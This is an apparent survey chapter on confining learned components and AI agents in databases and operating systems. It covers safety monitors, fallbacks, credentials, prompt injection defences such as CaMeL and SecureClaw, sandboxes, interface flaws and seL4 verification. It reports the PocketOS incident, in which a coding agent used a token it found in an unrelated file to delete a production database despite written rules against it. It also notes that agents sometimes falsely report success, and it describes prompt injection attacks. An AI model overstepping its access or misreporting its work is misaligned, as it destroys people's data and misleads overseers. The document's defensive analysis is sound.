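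In their other test, a rover with a top speed of about 3 metres per second drove down a corridor while a laser scanner measured the distance to walls and obstacles. As the rover got closer to one, the trusted side limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the speed limits took effect in the curves, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

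That attack changed only the network's output, so it tested the speed limits but not the hypervisor's resistance to a break-in. Three of the seven authors hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor. The stronger result is that a simple monitor prevented collisions in these tests without access to the network's internals.

### When there is no safe fallback

After an emergency stop, a person has to give approval before the rover's network can drive again. The rover can safely stand still in a corridor, but a drone can't safely switch off its motors in the air. It needs a second controller that can land it, and the monitor has to switch to that controller while the drone still has enough height and battery power. Without this controller, detecting the network's mistake won't prevent a crash.

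Computer systems usually have more options. For example, sched_ext can return every task to the default scheduler, and Baihe can return to PostgreSQL's estimates. But a fallback can also be too slow for the load. If an operator buys half as many servers because a learned optimiser has halved the work per query, switching the optimiser off doubles the load on servers with no spare capacity. Saxena and colleagues reserve their most drastic action, ending low-priority tasks, for cases where falling back isn't feasible. Linux does something similar when it runs out of memory. Ending tasks keeps the rest of the system running, but the users of those tasks lose their work.

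Some jobs have no conventional method. If a query uses a model to sort customer complaints by subject, no hand-written function can supply the right subject when the model gets it wrong. Any subject on the list is a valid answer, so a wrong one goes straight into the result. The core can keep the original text, store the model's answer in a separate column and record which version of the model produced it. Someone can then check a sample of the answers and run a better model on the same complaints.

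Rerunning a model can't restore deleted data. If a model picks out old records for deletion, the core can hide them for a month before erasing them, so that users have time to notice a mistake. When an action can't be delayed or undone, the core needs a reliable check before acting. Without one, the model should only make a recommendation to a person.

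## What changes when the learned component is an agent with credentials?

A row estimator can only return a number, which the planner can ignore. A language-model agent issues commands, such as a query that changes a table or a request to shut down a server. It usually sends them with a credential, which is a password or secret token that carries the rights of some account. If an agent logs in as an administrator and deletes every row in a table, PostgreSQL carries out the command as it would for a person. Memory isolation doesn't prevent this, so the agent has to be limited by the rights attached to its credential.

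### The confused deputy

A program can also do damage by using a permission for a purpose that nobody intended. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

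The compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own directory permission, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular write. Checking for the billing file's name would not have protected the directory's other sensitive files. The engineers added a system call that let a program choose between the two sources, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which work for files much as CHERI's capabilities work for memory. A capability identifies a file and permits the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use a separate one for its statistics. A user with no right to change the billing file would not have a capability for it, and so could not give one to the compiler.

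An agent is especially easy to confuse because it receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Suppose an assistant is allowed to read and send a user's email, and a stranger emails it a request to forward the whole mailbox. The model may treat that request as the user's and carry it out with the user's rights. This attack is called *prompt injection*. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that no known method reliably makes a model follow instructions in one part of its text and ignore them in another.

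### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can misapply its authority without any attacker. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion of its database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder described the events the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*):

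1. A coding agent, the tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. It ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove internet domain names.
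4. It sent one delete request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume contained the production database, the one that live customers depended on. The volume's backups were on the same volume and went with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what produced the command. But the agent was also under written rules against destructive actions, and they didn't prevent this one. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

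Reports differ on whether PocketOS lost its data for good. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Early articles therefore described a lasting loss. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) called the loss of data from the months since that backup permanent, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover recent data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

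Railway explained on 29 April that it keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The delete request had also removed the backups from the customer's view, so they seemed to be gone. The later reports are more reliable about the backups, because both the customer and Railway confirm the recovery. Still, on the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived at rental businesses that couldn't find their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

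### Which boundary would have stopped it?

Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups. Several other boundaries could have stopped the sequence earlier.

| Step | Boundary that should have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent read a token from an unrelated file | A sandbox containing only the files needed for the task |
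| The token worked on the production system | A token valid only in the test environment |
| A token meant for domain names could delete a volume | A token that permits only changes to domain names |
| Railway deleted the volume immediately | A delay, or approval through a channel the agent cannot use |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | Backups that the token has no right to delete |

Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and an operator could limit a project token to one environment, so Crane's complaint that every Railway token had unlimited power was too broad. But Abdelwahab acknowledges that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token for the whole account. The tokens differ in where they work, and the post mentions no simple token that allows domain changes but not deletions.

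In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup's database*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the incident an access-control failure. Aaron Rose of Check Point recommends giving each agent its own account, with only the privileges it needs and its own audit trail. A separate account would also let an operator revoke the agent's access without locking out people and programs that would otherwise share its token.

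The 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices in time. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon is gone by Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen. The delay also doesn't cover commands run inside the database, because those leave the volume in place. *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a post by denseflux on Railway's forum, describes an agent that was asked to install a new program with its own database. The agent instead connected the program to the production database, which overwrote the data. Railway replied automatically that it does not restore data after actions that users initiate.

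### Limiting an agent inside the database

The database server can enforce narrower limits than its host. Suppose an agent has to remove one rental company's duplicate bookings from a PostgreSQL table that holds the bookings of many companies.

An administrator first creates a *role*, an account with its own list of rights. The role may read and delete bookings but has no access to payments. It doesn't own the bookings table, so it cannot drop the table. But it can delete every row, because PostgreSQL grants the right to delete for the table as a whole.

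*Row-level security* narrows this right to certain rows. The administrator attaches a condition to the table, such as "the booking belongs to the company assigned to this role", and the server applies it to every query the agent sends. The condition must depend on something the agent cannot change. Many applications store the current company's number in a session setting, which an agent that writes its own SQL could change. Superusers, and normally the table's owner, bypass these conditions.

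If the agent only has to find the duplicates, it can work on a *read-only replica*, a second server that continuously copies the main one and rejects all other changes. The replica also copies the accounts, so the agent's password may work on the main server unless the administrator blocks it there. A backup is still necessary, because the replica soon repeats any deletion made on the main server.

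To delete the duplicates, the agent can pass its command to a small trusted program that runs it in a *transaction*, a group of changes that the server either keeps or discards together. The program then counts the deleted rows and cancels the transaction if the count is over a set limit, such as 40,000 rows when the limit is 50. The program must hold the database connection itself and reject any command that would end the transaction early. Otherwise the agent could make the deletion permanent before the check.

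A transaction is less suitable when a person has to approve the changes, because anyone else who wants to change the same bookings has to wait until the transaction ends.

### Branches for agents

A *copy-on-write branch* gives the agent a separate version of the database to change. At first, the branch shares all its pages with the original. When the agent changes a page, the system writes a new copy for the branch and leaves the original alone. If the agent changes 1,000 pages of 8 kilobytes each in a 100-gigabyte database, the branch needs only about 8 megabytes for the changed pages. A person can compare the branch with the original and approve or discard the changes.

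When a manager approves the agent's work, the core should apply only the approved deletions to the production database, and skip any booking that has changed since the agent started its branch. Suppose the agent starts its branch at nine o'clock, a customer extends a booking at ten, and the manager approves the work at eleven. Replacing the production database with the branch would erase the customer's extension.

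Agents may need many branches at once. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) predicts that agents could become the main users of databases, each sending hundreds or thousands of requests a second. Many of these requests would be exploratory, because an agent often doesn't know what the data look like or how the system stores them. The paper proposes redesigning databases to exploit the overlap between these requests and steer agents towards more promising ones.

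*BranchBench* (2026) tests databases on this kind of work. An agent creates a branch, makes changes, evaluates the result and decides which branch to continue from. The benchmark covers five applications, including software engineering, reproducing failures and cleaning data. No single branching method suits all of these applications. A method that creates branches quickly may slow down when the agent changes a lot of data, and one that keeps a long history may have high overhead when an agent creates many branches at once.

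Table permissions also don't limit the load that heavy exploration puts on the server. PostgreSQL lets an administrator cap each role's connections. It can also stop queries that run too long, but a role can change that time limit for its own session, so a program outside the agent's control should enforce the limit. A branch that contains copies of customers' records needs the same protection against reading as the original.

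### Sandboxes for coding agents

A coding agent needs to run programs, including ones it has just written. An operator can run them in a process that can access only the project's files, make only certain system calls and reach only certain network addresses. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation. gVisor, a Google tool, provides an intermediate level of isolation by handling most system calls in an ordinary program, so they don't go directly to the host's kernel.

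These sandboxes control access to files and network connections without interpreting what a request means. Tallam and Miller point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that if a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) likewise describes the rules in sandboxed shells and Python interpreters as coarse-grained.

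A credential inside the sandbox makes this gap much larger. If the PocketOS agent had run in a virtual machine or on a separate computer that held the token and could connect to Railway, the delete request would still have left through a permitted connection. Any program in the sandbox could also read the token and send it elsewhere, and an attacker could then use it without entering the sandbox.

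The operator can instead keep the credential outside and let the agent propose actions. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, built a system in which only a trusted program, the *executor*, can call outside services. If an agent has to send an invoice to a manager, the system works as follows:

1. A trusted gateway stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary.
2. The agent proposes sending the invoice with that number to the manager's address.
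3. The gateway adds the user's identity and other details, and a policy program approves or rejects the complete request. An approval includes a code computed from the whole request with a secret key.
4. The executor recomputes the code and checks that the approval is recent and unused. It then retrieves the invoice and sends it.

If the agent changes the recipient after step 3, the code no longer matches and the executor does not run the action. Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the emails, web pages and other data an agent reads. Attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.64% of the time against SecureClaw. SecureClaw also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.1% to 60.8%. It does not guarantee that an approved action is what the user wanted, so a policy that allowed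 the agent to delete production volumes would have allowed the PocketOS deletion.

### CaMeL

SecureClaw checks an action after the agent has proposed it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also prevents hostile text from choosing the actions. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning". It uses two language models and a conventional interpreter, a program that runs code one step at a time. Willison, who had proposed an earlier design with two models, explains CaMeL with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

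1. The *privileged model* sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. The interpreter runs the first step and labels the email as untrusted.
3. The *quarantined model*, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
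4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy allows only known recipients and the address is new, it asks the user.

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the interpreter, which is part of the trusted core, needs the labels and the policy.

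In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare defences, including CaMeL, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded in 57.7% of attempts without a defence and in none with CaMeL, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.0% to 53.6%. The comparison is approximate because they could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used its published figures. CaMeL also needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

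The same comparison included a much simpler defence, in which another language model removed suspicious instructions from whatever the agent read. This also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the benchmark's attacks weak, and a filter isn't guaranteed to stop new ones. Willison argues that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

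CaMeL works better with newer models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tasks among cooperating agents and tested five models. Putting CaMeL around each agent reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On AssetOpsBench, another benchmark, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

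The few attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. The first agent treated some text as untrusted data but included it in a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped these attacks too. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't measure how much CaMeL would help it against stronger attacks.

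Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without data policies, so their results reflect only the effect of the fixed plan. Adding policies may reduce task completion much more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed.

They also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program sets a flag to "no" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the flag keeps its old value, which reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL still labels the flag public because the program never changed it. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that its labels track such flows. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

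Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to fit into this design, because they normally look at each new screen before choosing what to do. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still display a fake cookie notice that led the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the command is only a click at some position on the screen.

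Shell commands cause similar trouble. *INFUSE* (2026) applied a simplified check based on CaMeL's principle to agents' shell commands, and attacks succeeded about as often as without it. The result applies only to this check, which left out most of CaMeL.

CaMeL might not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, because no attacker was involved. A plan written before the credential error appeared would probably not have included a deletion, but only a rule about the delete request itself would have guaranteed that none happened.

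### Can a computer check an agent's rules exactly?

Steinder and Franke (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that agents need a new layer of system software to enforce restrictions that an agent might not follow if they were only in its prompt. They compare this layer with the rules that Linux applies to system calls. The kernel can evaluate those rules quickly, and with the same result each time, because they refer to a call's number and arguments. An agent's instructions are in ordinary language, however. If a user asks it to "clean up old records", no such rule determines which records are old or whether the user meant to delete them. Many current guardrails therefore use another language model to judge, and its answer may vary.

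The permissions an agent needs also change with each task the user gives it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an ordinary app, by contrast, does a fixed set of things, so its developer can write its policy before anyone installs it. A language model could write a new policy for each of an agent's tasks, but according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), this makes the trusted computing base probabilistic, because nothing guarantees that the policy grants only the necessary rights.

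Exact rules are still possible for many actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) lets users write policies in Datalog, a language of logical rules. Before each action, a monitor checks the proposed action and the record of earlier ones against the policy, then allows or blocks the action. *Language-Based Agent Control* has agents write programs in a language whose type system enforces the policy. Both approaches require someone to translate the user's wishes into terms the software can check.

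The PocketOS case shows how much depends on that translation. One rule the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a version-control tool, unless the user asked for them. A person would probably understand that deleting a production database is forbidden too, but the rule doesn't mention it. A rule that no request from the test environment may delete a production volume needs much less interpretation, because the request contains the volume's identifier and the host can look up which environment the volume belongs to.

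Steinder and Franke propose a similar check for every tool an agent uses. The system would classify each action as reversible, possible to compensate for, or irreversible, and require extra authorisation for the last group. It would also keep logs that the agent cannot alter, because agents sometimes falsely report success. Much of this is still a research agenda, and someone would have to keep the classifications up to date. For example, customers could not undo Railway's delete request on 24 April, but by the end of the month they had 48 hours to do so.

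## What can still fail at the boundary or inside the core?

A rule against deleting production volumes works only if the trusted code that reads an agent's requests applies it correctly. The trusted code that reads a row estimator's replies can write anywhere in the server process's memory. A mistake in either piece of code can let a confined component do the damage that its boundary should prevent.

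### Replies that corrupt the core

Suppose a model chooses among 40 sets of planner hints and returns the number of its choice. The core keeps the hints in an array and uses the number as an index. If the model returns 5,000,000 and the core doesn't check it, the core reads memory far beyond the array. If it then records the query's running time at the same position, it overwrites whatever is there. The hardware allows both accesses because the core makes them with its own rights. To prevent this, the core has to check the number against the array's size before using it.

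Addresses and lengths passed across the boundary are riskier. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from ImageMagick, a program that edits and converts images. An isolation tool called Cali moves one of ImageMagick's libraries, Ghostscript, into a separate process because the library has a history of serious bugs. Ghostscript can still send ImageMagick a request to run a function that copies a message. The request contains the destination address, the message's address and its length, and the function checks none of them. An attacker who controls Ghostscript can therefore write any data anywhere in ImageMagick's memory, any number of times.

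The core should never accept an address from the component. Instead, it can keep its own table of buffers and let the component refer to them by number. It then checks that the number is in the table and that the length the component supplies fits the buffer. It also has to reject negative lengths, because −1 becomes a very large number when C code converts it to an unsigned integer.

Even a simple range check can miss an invalid value. A floating-point reply can hold a special value called "not a number", which is neither smaller nor larger than any other value. A check that rejects row counts below zero or above the size of the table therefore lets it through. The check can exclude it by accepting only counts that are at least zero and at most the size of the table.

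The core can also leak data to the less trusted component. C compilers often leave unused gaps between the fields of a record, which may still contain part of a password or an address from the core's memory. If the core copies the whole record into a message, the component receives the leftover bytes too. The core can avoid this by filling the message with zeros before writing the fields.

### Data that changes after the check

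If the core and the component share memory, the component can change a value after the core has checked it:

1. The estimator puts an 8-byte reply in shared memory and writes the length, 8, in front of it.
2. The core reads the length and confirms that the reply fits its private 8-byte buffer.
3. The estimator changes the length to 8,000.
4. The core reads the length again in order to copy the reply, and writes 8,000 bytes into the 8-byte buffer.

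Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use error. It can occur even if the source code reads the length only once, because a C compiler may fetch an ordinary variable from memory a second time. The remedy is to copy the length into private memory with a read that the compiler cannot repeat, check the copy, and never read the original again. When the data are too large to copy quickly, the core can instead remove the component's write access until the core has finished with them.

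If the core waits for a lock in shared memory that the component never releases, the core waits forever. The core should therefore keep its locks in private memory and put a time limit on anything it waits for.

### How common are interface flaws?

Lefeuvre and colleagues measured how often such flaws appear when a developer puts a boundary inside an existing program, testing 39 possible boundaries in 25 popular applications. Their tool, ConfFuzz, runs the program normally but changes the arguments, return values and shared data that cross the boundary, as a hostile component could. When a bug detector reports a memory error on the other side, ConfFuzz looks for the smallest set of changes that reproduces the crash.

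The tests caused 15,371 crashes from 629 distinct flaws. In 379 of these flaws, a component harmed the program that called it, as a hostile row estimator might harm a planner. About a third of the 379 made the program write to memory it shouldn't have, and the component could usually influence the address. The other 250 flaws would let a compromised program attack a component it calls, such as one that guards encryption keys.

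| Program | Component | Functions tested | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache web server | Module that formats text | 1 of 1 | 71 |
| Nginx web server | Internal functions that handle secret keys | 2 of 4 | 46 |
| Redis | RedisBloom module | 8 of 19 | 23 |
| Redis | RediSearch module | 18 of 33 | 21 |
| Test program for libxml2 | Functions that write XML | 47 of 47 | 0 |

The number of functions in an interface did not predict its safety well, as the first and last rows show. The complexity of the data mattered more, and a handful of complicated objects often accounted for most of an interface's flaws. Plug-in modules did much worse than libraries, probably because they tend to share more of the program's internal data. This suggests that database extensions are generally hard to secure, though a row estimator that exchanges only plain values and one number should be easier.

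Most of these programs treated the component as trusted, so the flaws are ones a developer would have to repair before isolating it. The count is probably too low, because ConfFuzz did not test for leaked data or for values that change after a check, and many tests exercised only part of an interface. Lefeuvre and colleagues also used the method to find a ten-year-old vulnerability in sudo, the standard Unix tool for running commands as another user.

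Tools can help repair these flaws. RLBox requires programmers to write a check before they use data from a sandbox, but it can't verify that the check is correct. CHERI's bounds would catch many bad addresses and lengths. Neither tool can determine which values are valid for the program, and many of the flaws require a redesigned interface.

### Paths around memory protection

Direct memory access bypasses the page tables, so a graphics processor could overwrite the accounts page if a faulty driver or a hostile job gave it the wrong address. The standard countermeasure is an IOMMU, which checks the addresses that devices use. The kernel should give the device access only to the buffers for its current job and revoke that access when the job ends.

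An IOMMU still leaves gaps. It grants access in whole pages, so the device can also reach any other data on the same page as a buffer. To save time, some systems briefly delay removing the device's access to old buffers. The graphics processor also has its own memory, where one user's data may remain for the next user's job unless the driver clears it.

A component may also learn secrets without reading the core's memory. If the two share a processor cache, the core pushes some of the component's data out when it loads its own, and the component then takes longer to read that data again. The component can tell from the delay which part of the cache the core used, and this may depend on a secret. This kind of leak is called a *timing side channel*.

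Nemati found a related attack that also relies on the cache but produces much clearer signals. It broke the isolation of software that researchers had verified using a processor model that omitted caches. The proof was valid for the model but did not cover this channel in the real machine. Nemati developed countermeasures and a way to repair the proof by including caches.

The standard countermeasure inside the core is to write code whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. PostgreSQL's May 2026 update fixed a timing channel in password comparison, according to daily.dev. Such a channel can arise when a comparison stops at the first wrong character, because it then takes longer when more of the leading characters are correct. Operating systems can also give programs separate parts of the cache or clear it when switching between them, though both measures slow the machine.

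A component can also stop the core by using up a resource they share. If the estimator's process leaks memory, Linux eventually kills a process to free some, and that may be one of PostgreSQL's. The server then restarts and disconnects everyone. If the estimator fills the disk that holds the recovery log, PostgreSQL cannot record changes and shuts down. The standard countermeasure is to limit each component's processor time, memory, disk space and open requests separately. Linux can apply many of these limits to a group of processes, so a memory leak endangers only the group that caused it.

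Attackers can also exhaust a component's own quota. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google counted 212 vulnerabilities disclosed this year in software that runs models for other programs. Nearly a quarter came from network interfaces that required no login or from servers that attackers could trick into sending requests for them. Such flaws can let an outsider use up the graphics processors or copy the model. If an attacker used up a row estimator's processors, the planner could still use PostgreSQL's statistics, provided it limits how long it waits for the estimator.

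### What do seL4's proofs establish?

All these countermeasures depend on the kernel. The strongest evidence that any general-purpose kernel is correct comes from seL4, a microkernel whose developers proved that its C code matches a specification. *PROMISE* (2026) describes this as the first machine-checked proof of its kind for a complete general-purpose operating-system kernel.

The specification is an abstract description of what each kernel operation may do. The proof links it to the C code through a relation *R*, where *R*(*a*, *c*) means that the abstract state *a* correctly describes the concrete state *c*. Leaving out some details, the proof shows that:

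if *R*(*a*, *c*) and the C code can move from *c* to *c*′, then the specification can move from *a* to some *a*′ with *R*(*a*′, *c*′).

The C code therefore never does anything the specification forbids, such as writing past the end of an array or following an invalid pointer. Further proofs show that the specification enforces access control and restricts the flow of information between programs. For some versions of the kernel, the developers also checked the compiled program against the C code, so those versions don't depend on the compiler being correct.

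The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as modeled and that the start-up code and hand-written assembly are correct. They also assume that devices don't write to memory they shouldn't, which requires either trusted drivers or a properly configured IOMMU. The information-flow proof doesn't cover timing. Each proof applies only to certain processors and build settings.

Misconfiguration can also break the isolation. If an engineer mistakenly gives a model's process write access to the database's memory, seL4 will allow the writes. seL4's proofs don't cover the drivers, file systems or databases that run on top of the kernel.

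Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, report that this guarantee took 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Lim and colleagues put the effort at 11 person-years, which probably leaves out the general proof tools. At 20 person-years per 8,700 lines, verifying the 24 million lines of Linux 6.4 would take about 55,000 person-years.

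### KataOS

In October 2022, Google announced KataOS, an operating system based on seL4 for small devices that run machine-learning applications, such as those that process sound or images from their surroundings. Google wrote almost all of it in Rust and planned a reference design, Sparrow, that would combine it with a secure hardware chip. The first release ran on a simulated 64-bit Arm machine and did not yet include the parts needed to load other developers' applications.

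seL4's proofs depend on the hardware and the configuration, so Google overstated the case in its announcement when it wrote that it was "logically impossible" for applications to breach the kernel's hardware protections. Google had also modified seL4 to reclaim memory after start-up, and a proof about the original code does not automatically cover a changed version. Google called the other system components "verifiably secure" but presented no proofs of them in the announcement.

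The basic design was sensible because a small verified kernel can isolate a faulty model from the rest of a device. It is unclear what became of KataOS after this release, or whether any device on sale has used it.

### AI-assisted audits

Most systems run on unverified kernels and databases, and AI tools are now finding large numbers of flaws in them. In October 2026, developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

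OpenAI audited the Linux kernel the same month (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, 2026). AI agents first selected the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters most for security. They reported 2,308 possible bugs and reproduced 1,724 of them. The audit found 948 distinct flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of the machine, at about $1,280 each. By the end of the ten-day project, Linux developers had fixed 61 of the flaws, were preparing fixes for 43 and were discussing 299 more.

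These results weaken the case for relying on an ordinary process to confine hostile code, because the process is only as secure as the kernel beneath it. A tightly sandboxed model can make far fewer system calls than an ordinary user, so it probably cannot reach many of the 948 flaws. Even so, a virtual machine or a separate computer now looks more worthwhile for code that might be hostile. The audit changes little for accidental stray writes, because a buggy runtime is very unlikely to exploit a kernel flaw by chance.

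PostgreSQL's November 2025 update fixed 2 vulnerabilities, according to the PostgreSQL Global Development Group's *PostgreSQL 18.1, 17.7, 16.11, 15.15, 14.20, and 13.23 Released!* (2025). An update a year later fixed 52. Network Security Magazine's *PostgreSQL Patches 52 Flaws, Including 22-Year-Old Bug Enabling Authenticated RCE* reports that one of them dates from May 2004. That flaw let a user change the type of a field in a record while old records still existed elsewhere in the server. The server might then read an old value as if it had the new type, which could let the user run code under the server's operating-system account.

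Some of the 52 flaws were in parts of the server that isolation designs depend on. Help Net Security lists flaws in PL/Perl, whose trusted version is supposed to confine users' functions, and in the import of planner statistics, which the planner needs when it falls back from a learned estimator. The same update fixed ordinary bugs that could corrupt backups, so an operator who relies on backups to undo an agent's mistakes should test restoring them.

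Audits make the core safer only after operators install the fixes. Google found that attackers had used 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. But they exploited one flaw, which an AI agent had found in a remote-access product, within four days of its disclosure. Half of the flaws that Google credits AI with finding could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers direct AI tools at the most sensitive software.

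### Is a rewrite still too expensive?

Rewriting software in a safer language would remove many memory errors at once, but Meignan--Masson and colleagues write that this is often prohibitively costly for a mature database with millions of lines of code. AI has greatly reduced one part of that cost. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervised Claude, which translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days. In *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*, Feng estimates that the AI cost $165,000, or about 31 cents a line, and reports that the Bun port broke 19 features that had worked before.

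PostgreSQL itself is a more direct test. Malis (2026), in *Postgres in Rust*, describes four attempts to translate it with AI, at a total cost of about $100,000:

1. The first attempt rebuilt the server one feature at a time and passed 96% of PostgreSQL's regression tests. Its planner represented queries differently from the original, so the remaining tests were impractical to fix.
2. An automatic translator produced 5.3 million lines of Rust that passed every test, ran about as fast as PostgreSQL and could work with existing extensions. But nearly all of the code was *unsafe* Rust, which permits the same memory errors as C.
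3. AI agents rewrote that code in separate pieces. About 10,000 connections between the pieces did not match, because the agents had translated the same data types in different ways.
4. The agents started again and checked the connections as they went. This version used mostly ordinary Rust and passed every test, but it was about eight times slower than PostgreSQL.

The second and fourth versions got the same test score, though only the fourth removed much of the risk of stray writes. Checking what queries return is therefore a poor test of memory safety. Feng adds that the project's public test program ran the tests one after another and with the setting that forces data to disk turned off, so the results don't show whether the server can handle many users at once or keep its data after a power failure, two of the main reasons to trust a database.

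The fourth version also does not support existing extensions. Supporting C extensions would bring back part of the original problem, because a C plug-in in a Rust server's process can still overwrite the buffer pool. Lim and colleagues note that Rust also allows other failures, such as memory leaks that exhaust a machine.

Speed may be easier to fix. Malis reported that a newer, then unreleased version was more than 50% faster than PostgreSQL on transactions. But tests don't always reveal that a rewrite is slow. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* measured an AI-written Rust version of SQLite that passed all its tests. It took 1,815 milliseconds to look up 100 rows by primary key, about 20,000 times as long as SQLite.

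Translating the code is therefore no longer prohibitively expensive, but developers must still test how the rewrite handles crashes, heavy loads and unusual queries, and adapt hundreds of extensions. Bun's developers had an advantage here because they were translating their own program and could fix regressions as users found them.

### Proofs written by AI

AI can also write proofs about existing code. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on seL4's proofs, and it proved 51.67% of 660 theorems whose proofs were kept out of the training data. The best earlier result was 27.06%, though on a different set of 340 theorems. The model was also given the definitions and supporting results that people had already worked out for each theorem, so the test was easier than verifying a new kernel from scratch.

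*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example from seL4 in which ordinary language models kept producing invalid proofs even after several rounds of error messages. The paper's system generates proofs one step at a time and uses fixed rules to repair mistakes in each step.

In a much larger project, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code had proved by November that the encryption code in the messaging app Signal matches its specification (Tom's Hardware, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*). People and AI agents first described how an Arm processor and a Linux process behave, and then what the encryption should do. The agents wrote 1.2 million lines to check the reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million to link it to the compiled program. The proof covers the compiled program,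 so it doesn't depend on a compiler.

Google DeepMind's verification project took four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. It covered only part of Signal and built on earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation. The method correctly failed to verify old versions with known flaws. Encryption is a relatively favourable case because it has a precise mathematical specification. A database, by contrast, has to keep its data correct while many users change it at once and the machine may fail at any moment.

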